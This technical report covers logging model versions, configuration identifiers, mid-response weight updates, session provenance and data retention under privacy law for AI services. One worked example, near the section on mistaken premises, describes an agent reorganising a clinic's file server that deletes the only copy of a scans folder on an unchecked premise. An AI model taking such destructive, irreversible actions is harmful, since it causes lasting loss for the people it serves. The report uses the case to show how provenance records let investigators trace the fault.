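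OpenTelemetry still gives these conventions the status "Development", so their names and definitions can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by August 21. Logging libraries built for version 1.36 of the conventions or earlier are supposed to keep sending the old fields by default, so two services can record the same fact under different names, such as gen_ai.system and its replacement, gen_ai.provider.name.

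On November 28, 2026, *Gen AI*, the field list on OpenTelemetry's main site, had no field for a weights digest, a prompt version or a serving build. The separate repository can add fields without changing that list. The closest existing fields are gen_ai.prompt.name and gen_ai.agent.version. The prompt name doesn't reliably identify the prompt's text, because somebody can edit the text and keep the name. The agent version field could hold the harness version if the operator updates it at every release. An operator can cover the missing fields with one custom attribute containing the configuration identifier.

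### What OpenAI returns to its customers

OpenAI's Responses API, which other companies use to build on its models, returns the model ID, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings, the tools and the service tier. If the customer uses a prompt template stored with OpenAI, the response also has fields for the template's ID and version. As of November 25, 2026, no field identified the weights or the serving build.

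A model ID can also cover more than the model itself. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four models. Each pairs a model with a harness for clinical questions, and its web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. If the medicines assistant ran on gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, that one ID would cover the weights, the harness and the index. The ID alone would not show whether OpenAI had updated any of them.

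The openai-version header gives the version of the API, currently 2020-10-01, rather than the model. The x-request-id header is more useful, and OpenAI recommends logging it to make troubleshooting with its support team easier. Customers can also attach up to 16 labels of their own to a response, each with a value of up to 512 characters. A configuration identifier has 64 characters as text, so a customer can store it in a label and then find the same response in its own records and in OpenAI's.

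### The system_fingerprint field

OpenAI used to give customers some information about the build that served their requests. In November 2023 it introduced system_fingerprint, a short code such as fp_772e8125bb, and a setting that let customers choose the seed. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) described the code as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. If a customer repeated a request with the same seed and settings and got the same code, the answers would mostly be identical. A different code would indicate a change at OpenAI.

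In practice, one model could have several codes at once. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from spring 2024, a developer reported sending 100 requests to gpt-4-turbo. The thread lists four codes, which came back 54, 32, 10 and 4 times. If the requests were independent, the chance that any two had the same code was

0.54² + 0.32² + 0.10² + 0.04² ≈ 0.41.

Two requests would therefore have had different codes about 59% of the time, even with no new release. Contributors guessed that the chip type, the data centre or the customer's account tier might explain the differences.

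The codes were somewhat more useful when many could be compared. When the developer tested five models again on April 29, every code was new. A customer who had been collecting codes could have concluded that something had changed at OpenAI, but not whether it was the weights, the software or the hardware. _j (2025), a contributor to the same forum, compared a changed fingerprint to being moved to a different model "with no changelog". Some models returned no code; a user reported this for gpt-4-0613 in *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*.

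The field's definition was also confusing. OpenAI wrote that the code changes whenever a customer changes the request's parameters, but in its own example the code stayed the same when OpenAI lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 and added a seed. A matching code also didn't guarantee a matching answer. Five requests in that example produced four different texts, even though the seed, settings and code were the same. _j gives a likely reason. A seed repeats the sampler's random numbers, but the model's probabilities differ slightly between runs, so the same random number can select a different token.

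By September 2026, OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference for its older chat interface, marked the system_fingerprint field as deprecated. The Responses API has neither that field nor a replacement. OpenAI's changelog entries from late June to November 24 don't mention the deprecation. OpenTelemetry still recommended recording system_fingerprint in April 2026, so customers who follow that advice may have no value to record.

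### Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Amazon

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, but its customers send requests to a deployment, which they create and name themselves. The name can be misleading. In the sample code of Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, the deployment is called "gpt-4o", while a comment describes the model behind it as "0125-preview", an older version of GPT-4. The sample response lists the model only as "gpt-4". A customer who logs only the request therefore records the deployment name but not the model version. To identify the model later, the customer has to keep a dated list of the model version behind each deployment.

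As of December 2025, Microsoft's documentation for this older interface still showed system_fingerprint in responses, with a warning that answers often vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. The sample response includes the content filter's results for categories such as violence and self-harm, but not the filter's version number. In Microsoft's Responses API, too, the model field of a request names a deployment.

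The other large providers returned less information about the serving build than OpenAI's fingerprint once did. In 2025, Anthropic's API returned a message ID and a model name, and Google's Gemini API returned a response ID and a modelVersion field. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from many companies, did not normally return a model name from its general-purpose Converse operation, so customers had to log the name they had sent. All three may have changed these fields since.

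How reliably a returned model name identifies the weights depends on the provider's policy. Anthropic's policy makes its model IDs reliable for this purpose, but the name gemini-3.7-flash stopped being reliable when Google redirected it in October 2026.

### Tool calls and sub-agents

An assistant may call several models and tools to produce one answer. Engineers link these steps by giving the whole task a trace identifier and each step a span identifier, and passing both along with every call. In the widely used W3C Trace Context format, a trace identifier takes 16 bytes and a span identifier 8. The medicines question might have produced this trace:

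| Step | Started by | What happened | Version recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | The harness received the question | Harness version |
| 2 | Step 1 | The main model asked for an interaction check and a leaflet summary | Configuration M |
| 3 | Step 2 | The interaction database returned its entry | Tool server version |
| 4 | Step 2 | A sub-agent summarised two leaflets | Configuration S |
| 5 | Step 1 | The main model wrote the answer | Configuration M |

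Suppose the sub-agent, which ran on a smaller model, left out a warning. The user's answer came from step 5, so a record of that step alone would lead an investigator to configuration M. With the trace identifier, the investigator can find all five steps and compare the leaflets with the summary from step 4. Each step needs its own version record because the trace identifier doesn't show what ran. Storing the identifiers of the trace, the step and its parent increases the basic row from 168 bytes to 200.

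Providers supply some of these links. In OpenAI's Responses API, a call_id connects a tool's output to the model's request for it, and a caller field distinguishes calls the model made directly from those made by a program the model wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which also has "Development" status, defines names for the steps of an agent's work. According to Wang, related conventions cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and include passing trace identifiers from the client to the tool server. But Wang notes that these spans exist only if the software involved produces them.

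A step without a parent usually means that a queue or tool server failed to pass on the identifiers. Steps inside the provider's systems are harder to recover. For example, a beta feature from OpenAI lets GPT-6.1 Sol delegate work to sub-agents within a single API request. The customer's tracing software can measure that request as a whole, but the customer depends on what OpenAI returns for information about the steps inside it.

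### How capture faults show up

If an operator logs the alias instead of the served model, the recorded version stays the same while the model's behaviour changes. To check for this, the operator can count the distinct values in the served-model field around a known release. OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest on October 7 and November 24, 2026. A customer whose records contain only "chat-latest" on both sides of those dates has recorded the alias. The customer can't recover the missing version by calling the alias later, and some names stop working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for dozens of model names, including the alias o1 and its snapshot.

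If a gateway copies the version from the deployment plan, its records show a cleaner switch than the one that happened. In the example with six servers, digests from the servers would change from A to B one server at a time. If every record changes at exactly 14:00, the values came from the plan.

Sampling is a more serious problem, because many tracing systems save money by keeping only a small share of traces. If a system keeps 1% of them, there is a 99% chance that it has no record of the response behind any given complaint. A canary that served 200 responses has a 13% chance of leaving no record (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Keeping every trace from the canary is difficult if the system chooses which traces to keep at the start of each request, because the attributes that OpenTelemetry lists for that choice include the requested model but not the served one, which only becomes available with the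 response. Version records are small enough to store for every response, separately from the sampled traces.

Logs can also disappear by accident, for example when a server crashes before sending its latest entries. The operator can detect such losses by comparing the number of responses it billed with the number of records it holds. If each server numbers its responses, gaps in the numbering show where the losses occurred. A new serving build that crashes often will lose a larger share of its records than a stable one, so the faulty version can appear rarer than it was.

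When defaults go unrecorded, the log has blank fields, or identical records for two periods in which behaviour differed. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its Agents API so that context compaction, which shortens a long conversation to make it fit, runs in the background. A customer who logged only the settings it had chosen would have identical entries from before and after that date. The example response in OpenAI's reference has the same problem, because it gives the reasoning effort as null.

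Retries cause trouble when the record of the second attempt overwrites the record of the first. Suppose a server running version A begins an answer and stalls after the user has read half of it. The gateway sends the question again, and a server running version B answers it. If both attempts share a response ID and the log keeps one row per ID, only B's record remains, although the user may have acted on A's text. The missing attempt can be revealed by a screenshot that doesn't match the stored output, a wait much longer than the recorded generation time, or a bill for more tokens than the records show. Giving each attempt its own number and row in the log prevents the loss.

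Some gateways reuse a stored answer when a question is repeated, so the record may list the current version even though an earlier one generated the text. These records have an output hash that matches an older record and a generation time close to zero. They should point to the original response and its configuration.

Operators can look for most of these faults before an incident. They can load a known version on one server and send it test questions, including one that relies on default settings, one that calls a tool and one that forces a retry. They then check whether the stored records contain the right version for every attempt and step.

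## Responses and sessions that span several versions

The basic row holds one configuration identifier, which is enough only if a single set of weights produced the whole response. Some systems load new weights partway through a response, so its beginning and end can come from different checkpoints. Long tasks raise a related problem even when each response comes from only one version, because later responses build on earlier ones that may have come from a different version.

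### New weights in the middle of a response

The practice comes from reinforcement learning. A training program needs many responses from the current model, and some take far longer than others. If it waits for the slowest one before updating the weights, many of its GPUs sit idle. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by generating responses and updating the weights at the same time.

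*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) went further and replaced the weights during generation. Each generating server repeatedly sends finished responses to the training program, fills the free places with new prompts, loads any new weights, and then produces the next token of every unfinished response. The weights can therefore change between any two tokens of a response. The server keeps the text so far and continues it with the new weights. On 128 GPUs, a model with 7 billion parameters reached the same rewards about twice as fast as when generation and training took turns.

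If θₜ stands for the weights that chose token t, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θₜ).

The model weights used to generate token t, θₜ, are normally the same throughout a response. If they change partway through, no single checkpoint produced the whole response.

Other developers have adopted the method. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) used it to train the model described in *INTELLECT-3*, and discarded any response that too many versions had contributed to. The system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) can stop a response at any token and resume it under a new checkpoint. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using up to 8,576 GPUs to generate responses. The servers picked up new weights at different times, so several versions ran at once and more than one could contribute to the same task.

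A model in training can be updated many times during a single task. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes training software from RadixArk, reports a median of 263 seconds per training step in one run. The software sends out new weights after every step by default, so an hour-long task at that pace would span 13 or 14 updates.

All of these are training systems, whose responses go to a training program and not to customers, so they aren't evidence that any company changes weights in the middle of a customer's answer. Frequent releases like Cursor's aren't evidence of it either, because a release schedule doesn't determine what happens to requests in progress. But vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, can both replace the weights of a running server.

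A pause in the middle of an answer is not evidence that the model version changed. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a serving system that pauses unfinished requests to free GPU memory and later resumes them on the same weights. An answer could come from two versions even if no running server changed its weights. If a server failed halfway through an answer, the gateway might send the unfinished text to another server, which might have a newer version.

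### A version for each token

Training systems often record which version chose each token, because the gradient has to be an average over the current model's own actions. If an older version chose a token, the training program corrects for this by multiplying the token's contribution by a ratio:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θ) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θₜ),

where θ stands for the current weights. If the older version gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token counts one and a half times as much. The server already has the lower number when it picks the token, so it can simply save it. The system that Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Li2SAO* stores the logarithm of this probability during generation. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, record a version number with it.

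Log-probabilities could also help explain an incident. If the version that wrote a dangerous word had given it a probability of 0.9, that version probably tended to give the same advice in that context. A probability of 0.001 suggests that the word was a rare result of random sampling. The record has to state whether the probability was measured before or after top-p sampling, which raises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

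For identification alone, a record for every token is wasteful, because the version changes far less often than the token does. The operator can store segments instead, each consisting of a version, a first token and a last token. Suppose the answer about the two medicines had 1,500 tokens, and the server loaded new weights after tokens 600 and 1,300:

| Version | First token | Last token |
|---|---:|---:|
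| A | 1 | 600 |
| B | 601 | 1,300 |
| C | 1,301 | 1,500 |

If the dangerous sentence runs from token 640 to token 670, version B wrote it, continuing an answer that A had begun. Each segment's record uses 32 bytes for the configuration identifier and 4 each for the positions of its first and last tokens, so the three segments take 120 bytes. Storing the identifier with every token would take 48,000. Recording the first token as well as the last shows when a segment is missing, because each segment should start right after the previous one ends.

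To use the table, an investigator has to find the token numbers of a sentence in the user's screenshot. Converting text back into tokens doesn't always give the original tokens. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a model to use a computer's command line, reports that this mismatch affected 2.6% of tokens in one audited run. The operator should therefore keep the original token IDs, or store each segment's position in characters as well as tokens.

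A single version field cannot describe a response generated by several model versions. The sample response in SGLang's documentation has one field, weight_version, for all 128 tokens, and its value is "default". The label is optional, and whoever loads the weights supplies it. Training systems also reduce several versions to one number when they only need to know how outdated a response is. *Miles v0.1* uses the oldest version in a group of responses, while Li and colleagues average over the tokens. An average lag of one version could mean that every token came from the previous version, or that half came from the current version and half from two versions back.

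Segments are also wrong if the version label changes but the weights don't. One update method in Miles sends each server only the bytes that changed since the previous version. By default, it encodes them so that applying the same update twice restores the old weights. Miles therefore computes a checksum for each part of the patched model and stops the update if any doesn't match. An operator who patched live servers this way would need the same check before starting a new segment.

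### The cache left by older weights

As a model processes text, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. The server stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. After a switch, the cache still holds keys and values computed with the old weights. In the example, version B produced token 601 partly from version A's cache.

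Piché and colleagues measured how much this matters by saving a checkpoint after each training step and generating texts of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next checkpoint about every 64 tokens. They then compared the token probabilities with those of the newest checkpoint. Keeping the old cache moved the probabilities only slightly further away than recomputing it did, and both methods stayed closer to the newest checkpoint than generating the whole text with an old one. The result held at three stages of training. However, each checkpoint was only one training step from the next, and the team tested one fairly small model on mathematics.

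Between public releases, which are much further apart, the effect varies widely. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave new releases their predecessors' caches and asked them to look up values in long lists. With lists of about 32,000 tokens, an updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 97.9% with either its own cache or its predecessor's. An updated Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 55.2% with its own cache to 13.0% with the old one. GLM-5.3 did slightly better with its predecessor's cache than with its own.

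In the same study, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not been post-trained, usually restated the question and scored 0%. With a cache from the post-trained version, the same weights scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens. Two responses with the same weights digest can therefore differ greatly if their caches came from different versions.

For this reason each segment should also include which version computed the cache, or at least whether the server recomputed it after the switch. The DeepSeek system reuses the saved cache under the new checkpoint, while Beam's servers keep the old cache until the current turn ends and process the whole text again at the start of the next turn. Even then they reuse the old version's choice of which experts, or groups of weights, should process each token.

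Old caches can also affect responses that begin after a release. Many services keep one cache for a system prompt that thousands of requests share. If a service keeps using that cache after the release, a response generated entirely by the new weights still depends on the old version's processing of the system prompt. Clearing these caches at each release prevents this, but the service must then compute them again.

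### Finishing on the old weights first

The alternative is draining, in which a server stops accepting requests, finishes its current ones on the old weights, and then loads the new weights. vLLM offers this as its "wait" mode. Its "abort" mode stops running requests and returns their partial output, and its "keep" mode pauses them and resumes them after the switch. The documentation for vLLM on Huawei's Ascend chips warns that a kept request can mix tokens and cache entries from the old and new weights.

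T1's training system also stops generation before each update, so no request spans two versions. The drawback is that a few very slow tasks would delay every update, so Yang and colleagues start about 560 tasks at a time, use the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest. In one step they cancelled 48 of 561. The cancelled tasks are disproportionately hard, so the model gets less practice at hard tasks. A single unresponsive machine can also delay the update for all the others.

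A live service can't readily cancel its customers' slowest requests, so it has to wait for them to finish. If the longest response takes d hours and a new version arrives every T hours, each server spends at most d/T of its time draining. With a release every five hours, that is about 3% if the longest response takes ten minutes, and 20% if it takes an hour. The service loses less capacity than this, since a draining server still works on its remaining requests.

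Switching versions in the middle of a response avoids most of this loss, but it complicates the records and leaves investigators with text from more than one version. For a live service with short responses, keeping each response to one version seems worth losing a few per cent of capacity. Training programs benefit more from switching early, and nobody acts on their responses.

### Sessions that outlast a release

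Draining keeps each response to one version, but a session can contain hundreds of responses. Suppose an agent works on a task for eight hours while the operator releases a checkpoint every five hours, roughly the pace Cursor reported for Composer. If tasks start at random times, 40% would start in the first two hours after a release and involve two checkpoints, because only one more release would happen before they finished. The other 60% would span two releases and involve three checkpoints.

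The operator could keep a session from spanning several versions by pinning it to the version it started with, but would then have to keep two or three versions running at all times. Sending every turn of a session to the same server, as Miles does to reuse the session's cache, is not enough, because the weights on that server can still change between turns.

After a release, the new version receives the session's history and continues the work. It treats the earlier version's plans, notes and conclusions much as it would its own. Recomputing the cache does not change this, because the new weights process the same words.

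Long sessions can also lose parts of their history in context compaction, when a model replaces older text with a summary. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, a wrong setting caused 98.3% of full-summary attempts to fail, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history instead. The agents repeated work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. An investigator who looked only at the weights would have missed the cause. The record should link each summary to the version that wrote it and to the messages it replaced.

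Versions can change within a session even without a release. A router may send easy turns to a small model and hard ones to a large model, or the harness may switch to a fallback model when the usual one is overloaded. A release can also mix versions within a session, as when a sub-agent that started on version B returns its findings to a main agent that now runs on C. The record should give both the model that responded and the reason a router or fallback rule chose it. Miles sets a good example by reporting an error when a request lacks the key that links it to a session. Silently routing the request another way would leave nothing in the logs to explain the slowdown that followed.

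### A mistaken premise from an earlier version

An agent might reorganise a clinic's file server from 09:00 to 17:00 while the operator releases version B at 10:00 and version C at 15:00.

| Time | Version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | A | The agent misread a backup log and noted that the folder "scans" appeared to be a duplicate |
| 13:10 | B | The agent summarised the session and wrote that "scans" was a duplicate and safe to delete |
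| 16:20 | C | The disk filled up, and the agent deleted "scans" |

The backup had failed, as the log reported, so the clinic lost its only copy. A record of the last response would identify only version C, and the operator might then roll back to B. But B could well have deleted the folder too, given the same summary. The mistaken premise came from A as a guess, and B restated it as fact.

Separate version records for the three responses would show that all three versions took part, but not where the premise came from. To trace the premise, the operator also has to record the origin of each passage in the model's input. A reference to the response the passage came from, with the passage's first and last token, takes 24 bytes, so references for 500 passages would take 12 kilobytes. The history grows mostly by adding text at the end, so each turn needs references only for the new text.

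The investigator could then trace the words "safe to delete" from C's input to B's summary, and follow the summary's link to the messages it replaced, which include A's note. The stored tool result would show what the log contained. A's reasoning about the log may be available only in the record of A's response, because many harnesses remove earlier reasoning from the history they send to the model.

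## How long to keep the records, and what privacy law allows

The clinic might not notice its scans are missing until eight months later, when a doctor asks for one. The operator could then trace the deletion to version A's note only if it still had the version records, the text of the session and enough of the old system to interpret them. These records differ greatly in size and in what they reveal about people, so it makes sense to give them different retention periods.

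The version data are the rows described earlier, which contain identifiers, times and hashes but no readable text. The content is the prompts, outputs, tool results and retrieved passages. The archive is the release register and the things it refers to, such as system prompts, code and weights. Memory notes affect a response much as a system prompt does, but they belong with the content because they describe a person. A retrieval index built from a customer's own files also belongs with the content.

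### What each kind of record costs to store

At 400 million responses a day, roughly the traffic of Cursor's Tab model in 2025, version rows of 200 bytes take up

400,000,000 × 200 bytes = 80 GB a day,

or about 29 TB a year. If the content of each response averages 10 KB, it takes up 4 TB a day and about 1.5 PB a year, fifty times as much. Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Holding one year of rows would then cost about $7,000 a year, and holding one year of content about $350,000. Backup copies multiply both figures, and an agent that reads long files can need far more than 10 KB per response.

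The size of the archive depends on the number of releases rather than on traffic. If each checkpoint takes up 1 TB, a model that changes twice a year adds 2 TB a year, while one that changes every five hours adds about 1.75 PB. The operator could store only the differences between successive checkpoints, but then one damaged file would make every later checkpoint unrecoverable until the next full copy. It could also keep all checkpoints for 30 days (144 TB) and only one a week after that. An investigator would then have to test the surviving checkpoints on either side of a deleted one, and could miss a fault that lasted a day.

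The register's text entries are tiny by comparison, and the operator should keep each one at least as long as any row that refers to it.

### How late complaints arrive

The right period depends on how long people take to complain. If F(T) is the share of incidents that reach the operator within T days of the response, then keeping records for T days loses a share of 1 − F(T). Suppose an operator looks back at 200 incidents and finds that 120 reached it within 30 days, another 50 within six months, another 24 within two years and the last 6 later still:

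| Records kept for | Incidents traceable | Incidents lost | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Six months | 170 | 30 | 15% |
| Two years | 194 | 6 | 3% |

Extending retention from 30 days to six months makes 50 more incidents traceable and takes another 12 TB of storage for rows or about 610 TB for content. Extending it from six months to two years makes another 24 traceable and takes a further 44 TB for rows or 2.2 PB for content. Rows are cheap enough to store in either case that the decision about keeping them depends on privacy rather than money.

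Figures like these tend to understate long delays. A product launched a year ago cannot yet have received a complaint about an answer from two years ago, and most of its answers are only a few months old. To estimate how many complaints come after six months, the operator should count only incidents from responses old enough to have drawn such a late complaint. Handling time also matters, because a complaint that arrives on day 29 is of little use if nobody opens it until day 35. A simple count also gives every incident equal weight, although a late complaint may be serious, such as a claim over an injury that took months to appear.

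Two scenarios from Ojewale and colleagues show why complaints can take months. In the first, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the customer finds out only months later, when the bank's underwriters examine the application. In the second, a health system's assistant drafts notes of patients' visits, and several months pass before the safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups. No single note would have drawn a complaint. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the reviewers need to know which model version produced the ordinary notes as well as the suspicious ones, so the operator can't wait for a complaint and then save only the records it concerns.

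### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. An operator may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and must not keep it in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can ask the operator to erase their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The GDPR gives stricter protection to information about a person's health, which questions about medicines often reveal.

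The operator has to choose how long to keep AI logs and justify that period, because the GDPR doesn't set one. The justification needs a specific purpose, such as tracing reported faults, rather than the chance that the logs might be useful one day. A table of past delays like the one above would support the period chosen. Where another law, such as the EU AI Act, sets a minimum period for certain logs, the operator has to keep those logs at least that long.

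Whether these duties apply to version rows depends on who holds the rows and what else that holder has. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, treats data as anonymous for a holder if the data do not relate to a person, or if the holder cannot identify that person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

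A register entry is not normally personal data, because it describes software that millions of people share, but a row that the operator can connect to an account is personal data. Deleting the account number may not change this, because the EDPB considers a person identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others and treat them differently, even without a name. One of its examples is a website that recognises visitors by their combination of browser, screen size and time zone.

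Experiment arms can work the same way. Suppose a million people use a product that is running 20 independent tests, each with two equally likely arms. There are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible combinations, so about 39% of users would have one that nobody else shares. With 30 tests, almost everyone would. Anyone with the table could follow many users from one session to the next, as long as those users stay in the same arms.

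The operator can reduce this risk by storing only the experiment arms that could have affected the response, rounding the times and removing the links between responses. Each of these steps also removes evidence. The Claude Code bug of 2026, for example, began only after a session had been idle for an hour, and an investigator with times rounded to the day could not have told which sessions had been idle that long. Keeping full records for the first few months and taking these steps later therefore seems better.

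Whether rows count as personal data also depends on the holder's role. According to the EDPB, a hosting company that stores rows on the operator's behalf must treat them as personal data if the operator can identify the users. The same rows may be anonymous when an independent research institute receives them. A contract that forbids the institute to identify anyone doesn't make them anonymous by itself, since the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB also advises treating a whole dataset as personal if it mixes personal and anonymous data and the holder doesn't handle them separately, so it is better to keep conversations and register entries in separate tables.

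### Why a plain hash of a prompt is not safe

The basic row uses a keyed hash for the input because anyone can hash a guess and compare it with a plain hash. Suppose a thief copies a table of plain SHA-256 hashes from the medicines assistant and also has its system prompt. With 2,000 medicines there are about 4 million ordered pairs, and 50 common ways of asking whether a pair is safe give about 200 million possible questions. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would test them all in a fifth of a second.

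A keyed hash prevents this. The operator computes

h = HMAC-SHA-256(K, input),

where HMAC is a standard keyed-hash method and K is a random key of 32 bytes. Without K, the thief can't check any of the guesses, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The operator does hold K and could run the same search, so for the operator the hash is still a pseudonym, a code that stands in for the original. According to Taylor Wessing's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), a law firm's summary of another EDPB draft, an organisation should store the information that allows re-identification separately. For the hashes, this means keeping K in a separate system that computes them on request and logs each request.

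The same question still gives the same hash each time, so a thief who also had an account could ask a question, find his own row and look for matching hashes. Adding the response ID to the input before hashing prevents this by making every input hash different. The output hash has to leave out the response ID so that it can help a user who has lost that ID. It does need the key, though, because an output such as "No, don't take them together" is about as easy to guess as the question.

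If the key K leaks, the rows lose this protection. The EDPB advises the organisation to then assess whether people have become identifiable and whether it must report a data breach. Using a new key each month limits a leak to one month's rows. Destroying an old key makes its hashes useless to everyone, so even the operator can no longer check a user's copy of an answer from that month.

### Proposed changes to the definition of personal data

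The legal definition of personal data came close to changing in 2026. A judgment of the EU's highest court, EDPS v SRB, implies that pseudonymised data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and not personal for one that can't. The European Commission proposed writing this idea into the GDPR's definition as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its proposal went further, adding that data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February that this would narrow the law beyond what the court had decided.

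On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add an article, 25a, on when pseudonymised data are personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). But The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the campaign group noyb, warns that user IDs, IP addresses and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR. As of November 24, the European Parliament had not adopted a position, and negotiations could not begin until it did, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The old definition therefore still applies. Under Lewis Silkin's reading of Article 25a, rows would remain personal data for an operator that can match them to its own accounts. The change would mainly help the operator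 share rows with outsiders.

A pending case about a baptismal register may matter more to operators who want to delete content but keep the record of which model version produced it. After leaving the Catholic Church, a man asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from the register, but it only struck through his details, leaving them legible. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave her opinion on October 1. She wrote that if erasure is due, the Church must obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of the baptism if these no longer identify him. By analogy, an operator could answer an erasure request by removing the text, the account link and the hashes, while keeping the date and the configuration identifier. But her opinion does not bind the court, and a baptismal register is quite different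 from a server log.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Providers usually keep API inputs and outputs for about a month. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Its Responses API also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Both companies may keep data longer to meet legal duties or when they suspect misuse. If a customer builds a product on either API and receives a complaint six weeks after a conversation, the only remaining copy may therefore be the customer's own, if the customer kept one.

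Anthropic keeps data from its other products for very different periods. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, but it may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user has allowed training on it. Anthropic keeps data from enterprise plans indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, according to its *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code.

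Under a zero-retention contract, the provider promises not to keep prompts or responses once it has answered. But data from OpenAI features that the contract doesn't cover, such as the Agents API, can still stay on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic has kept the results of its safety classifiers under such contracts.

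A provider that retains no content can still identify which model version produced an output. OpenAI's terms distinguish customer content from "system data", which covers account data, metadata and usage data without any content. A time, a server number and a configuration identifier fit that description. The two hashes fit less clearly, because they derive from the customer's text. The provider could return them to the customer instead of storing them, which would shrink the basic row from 168 bytes to 104. If the medicines assistant ran under a zero-retention contract, its operator would supply the question, the answer and the request ID, and the provider would look up the version. The provider could not search for other customers whose users had received the same advice. If the operator had kept no text either, the operator and provider could establish which version answered but could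 not recover the answer.

In 2026 both companies reconsidered zero retention, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stay there, so an investigator may need records from two companies.

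OpenAI took a different approach in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system in which automated checks look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, and the customer can choose to share the text for an investigation. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

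### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court order can also override retention promises. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in January 2025 they asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs. The magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set apart the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" that provide for deletion.

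The publishers asked again, and on May 13 the judge changed course. In her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she noted that OpenAI had still not told her whether it had taken or would take steps to preserve deleted chats without an order. The publishers' new letter also suggested that the number of deleted chats was significant. She told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user or a privacy law called for the deletion. Willison (2025) pointed out that this included temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

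The publishers argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to access paywalled articles, and that OpenAI's default policy might already have destroyed evidence (CyberInsider, *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely*). The judge wanted to know whether such evidence was more common in deleted chats than in surviving ones (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the preservation order an "overreach" that could undermine users' trust (The Decoder, *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*). A district judge upheld the order (Gülen, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, 2025).

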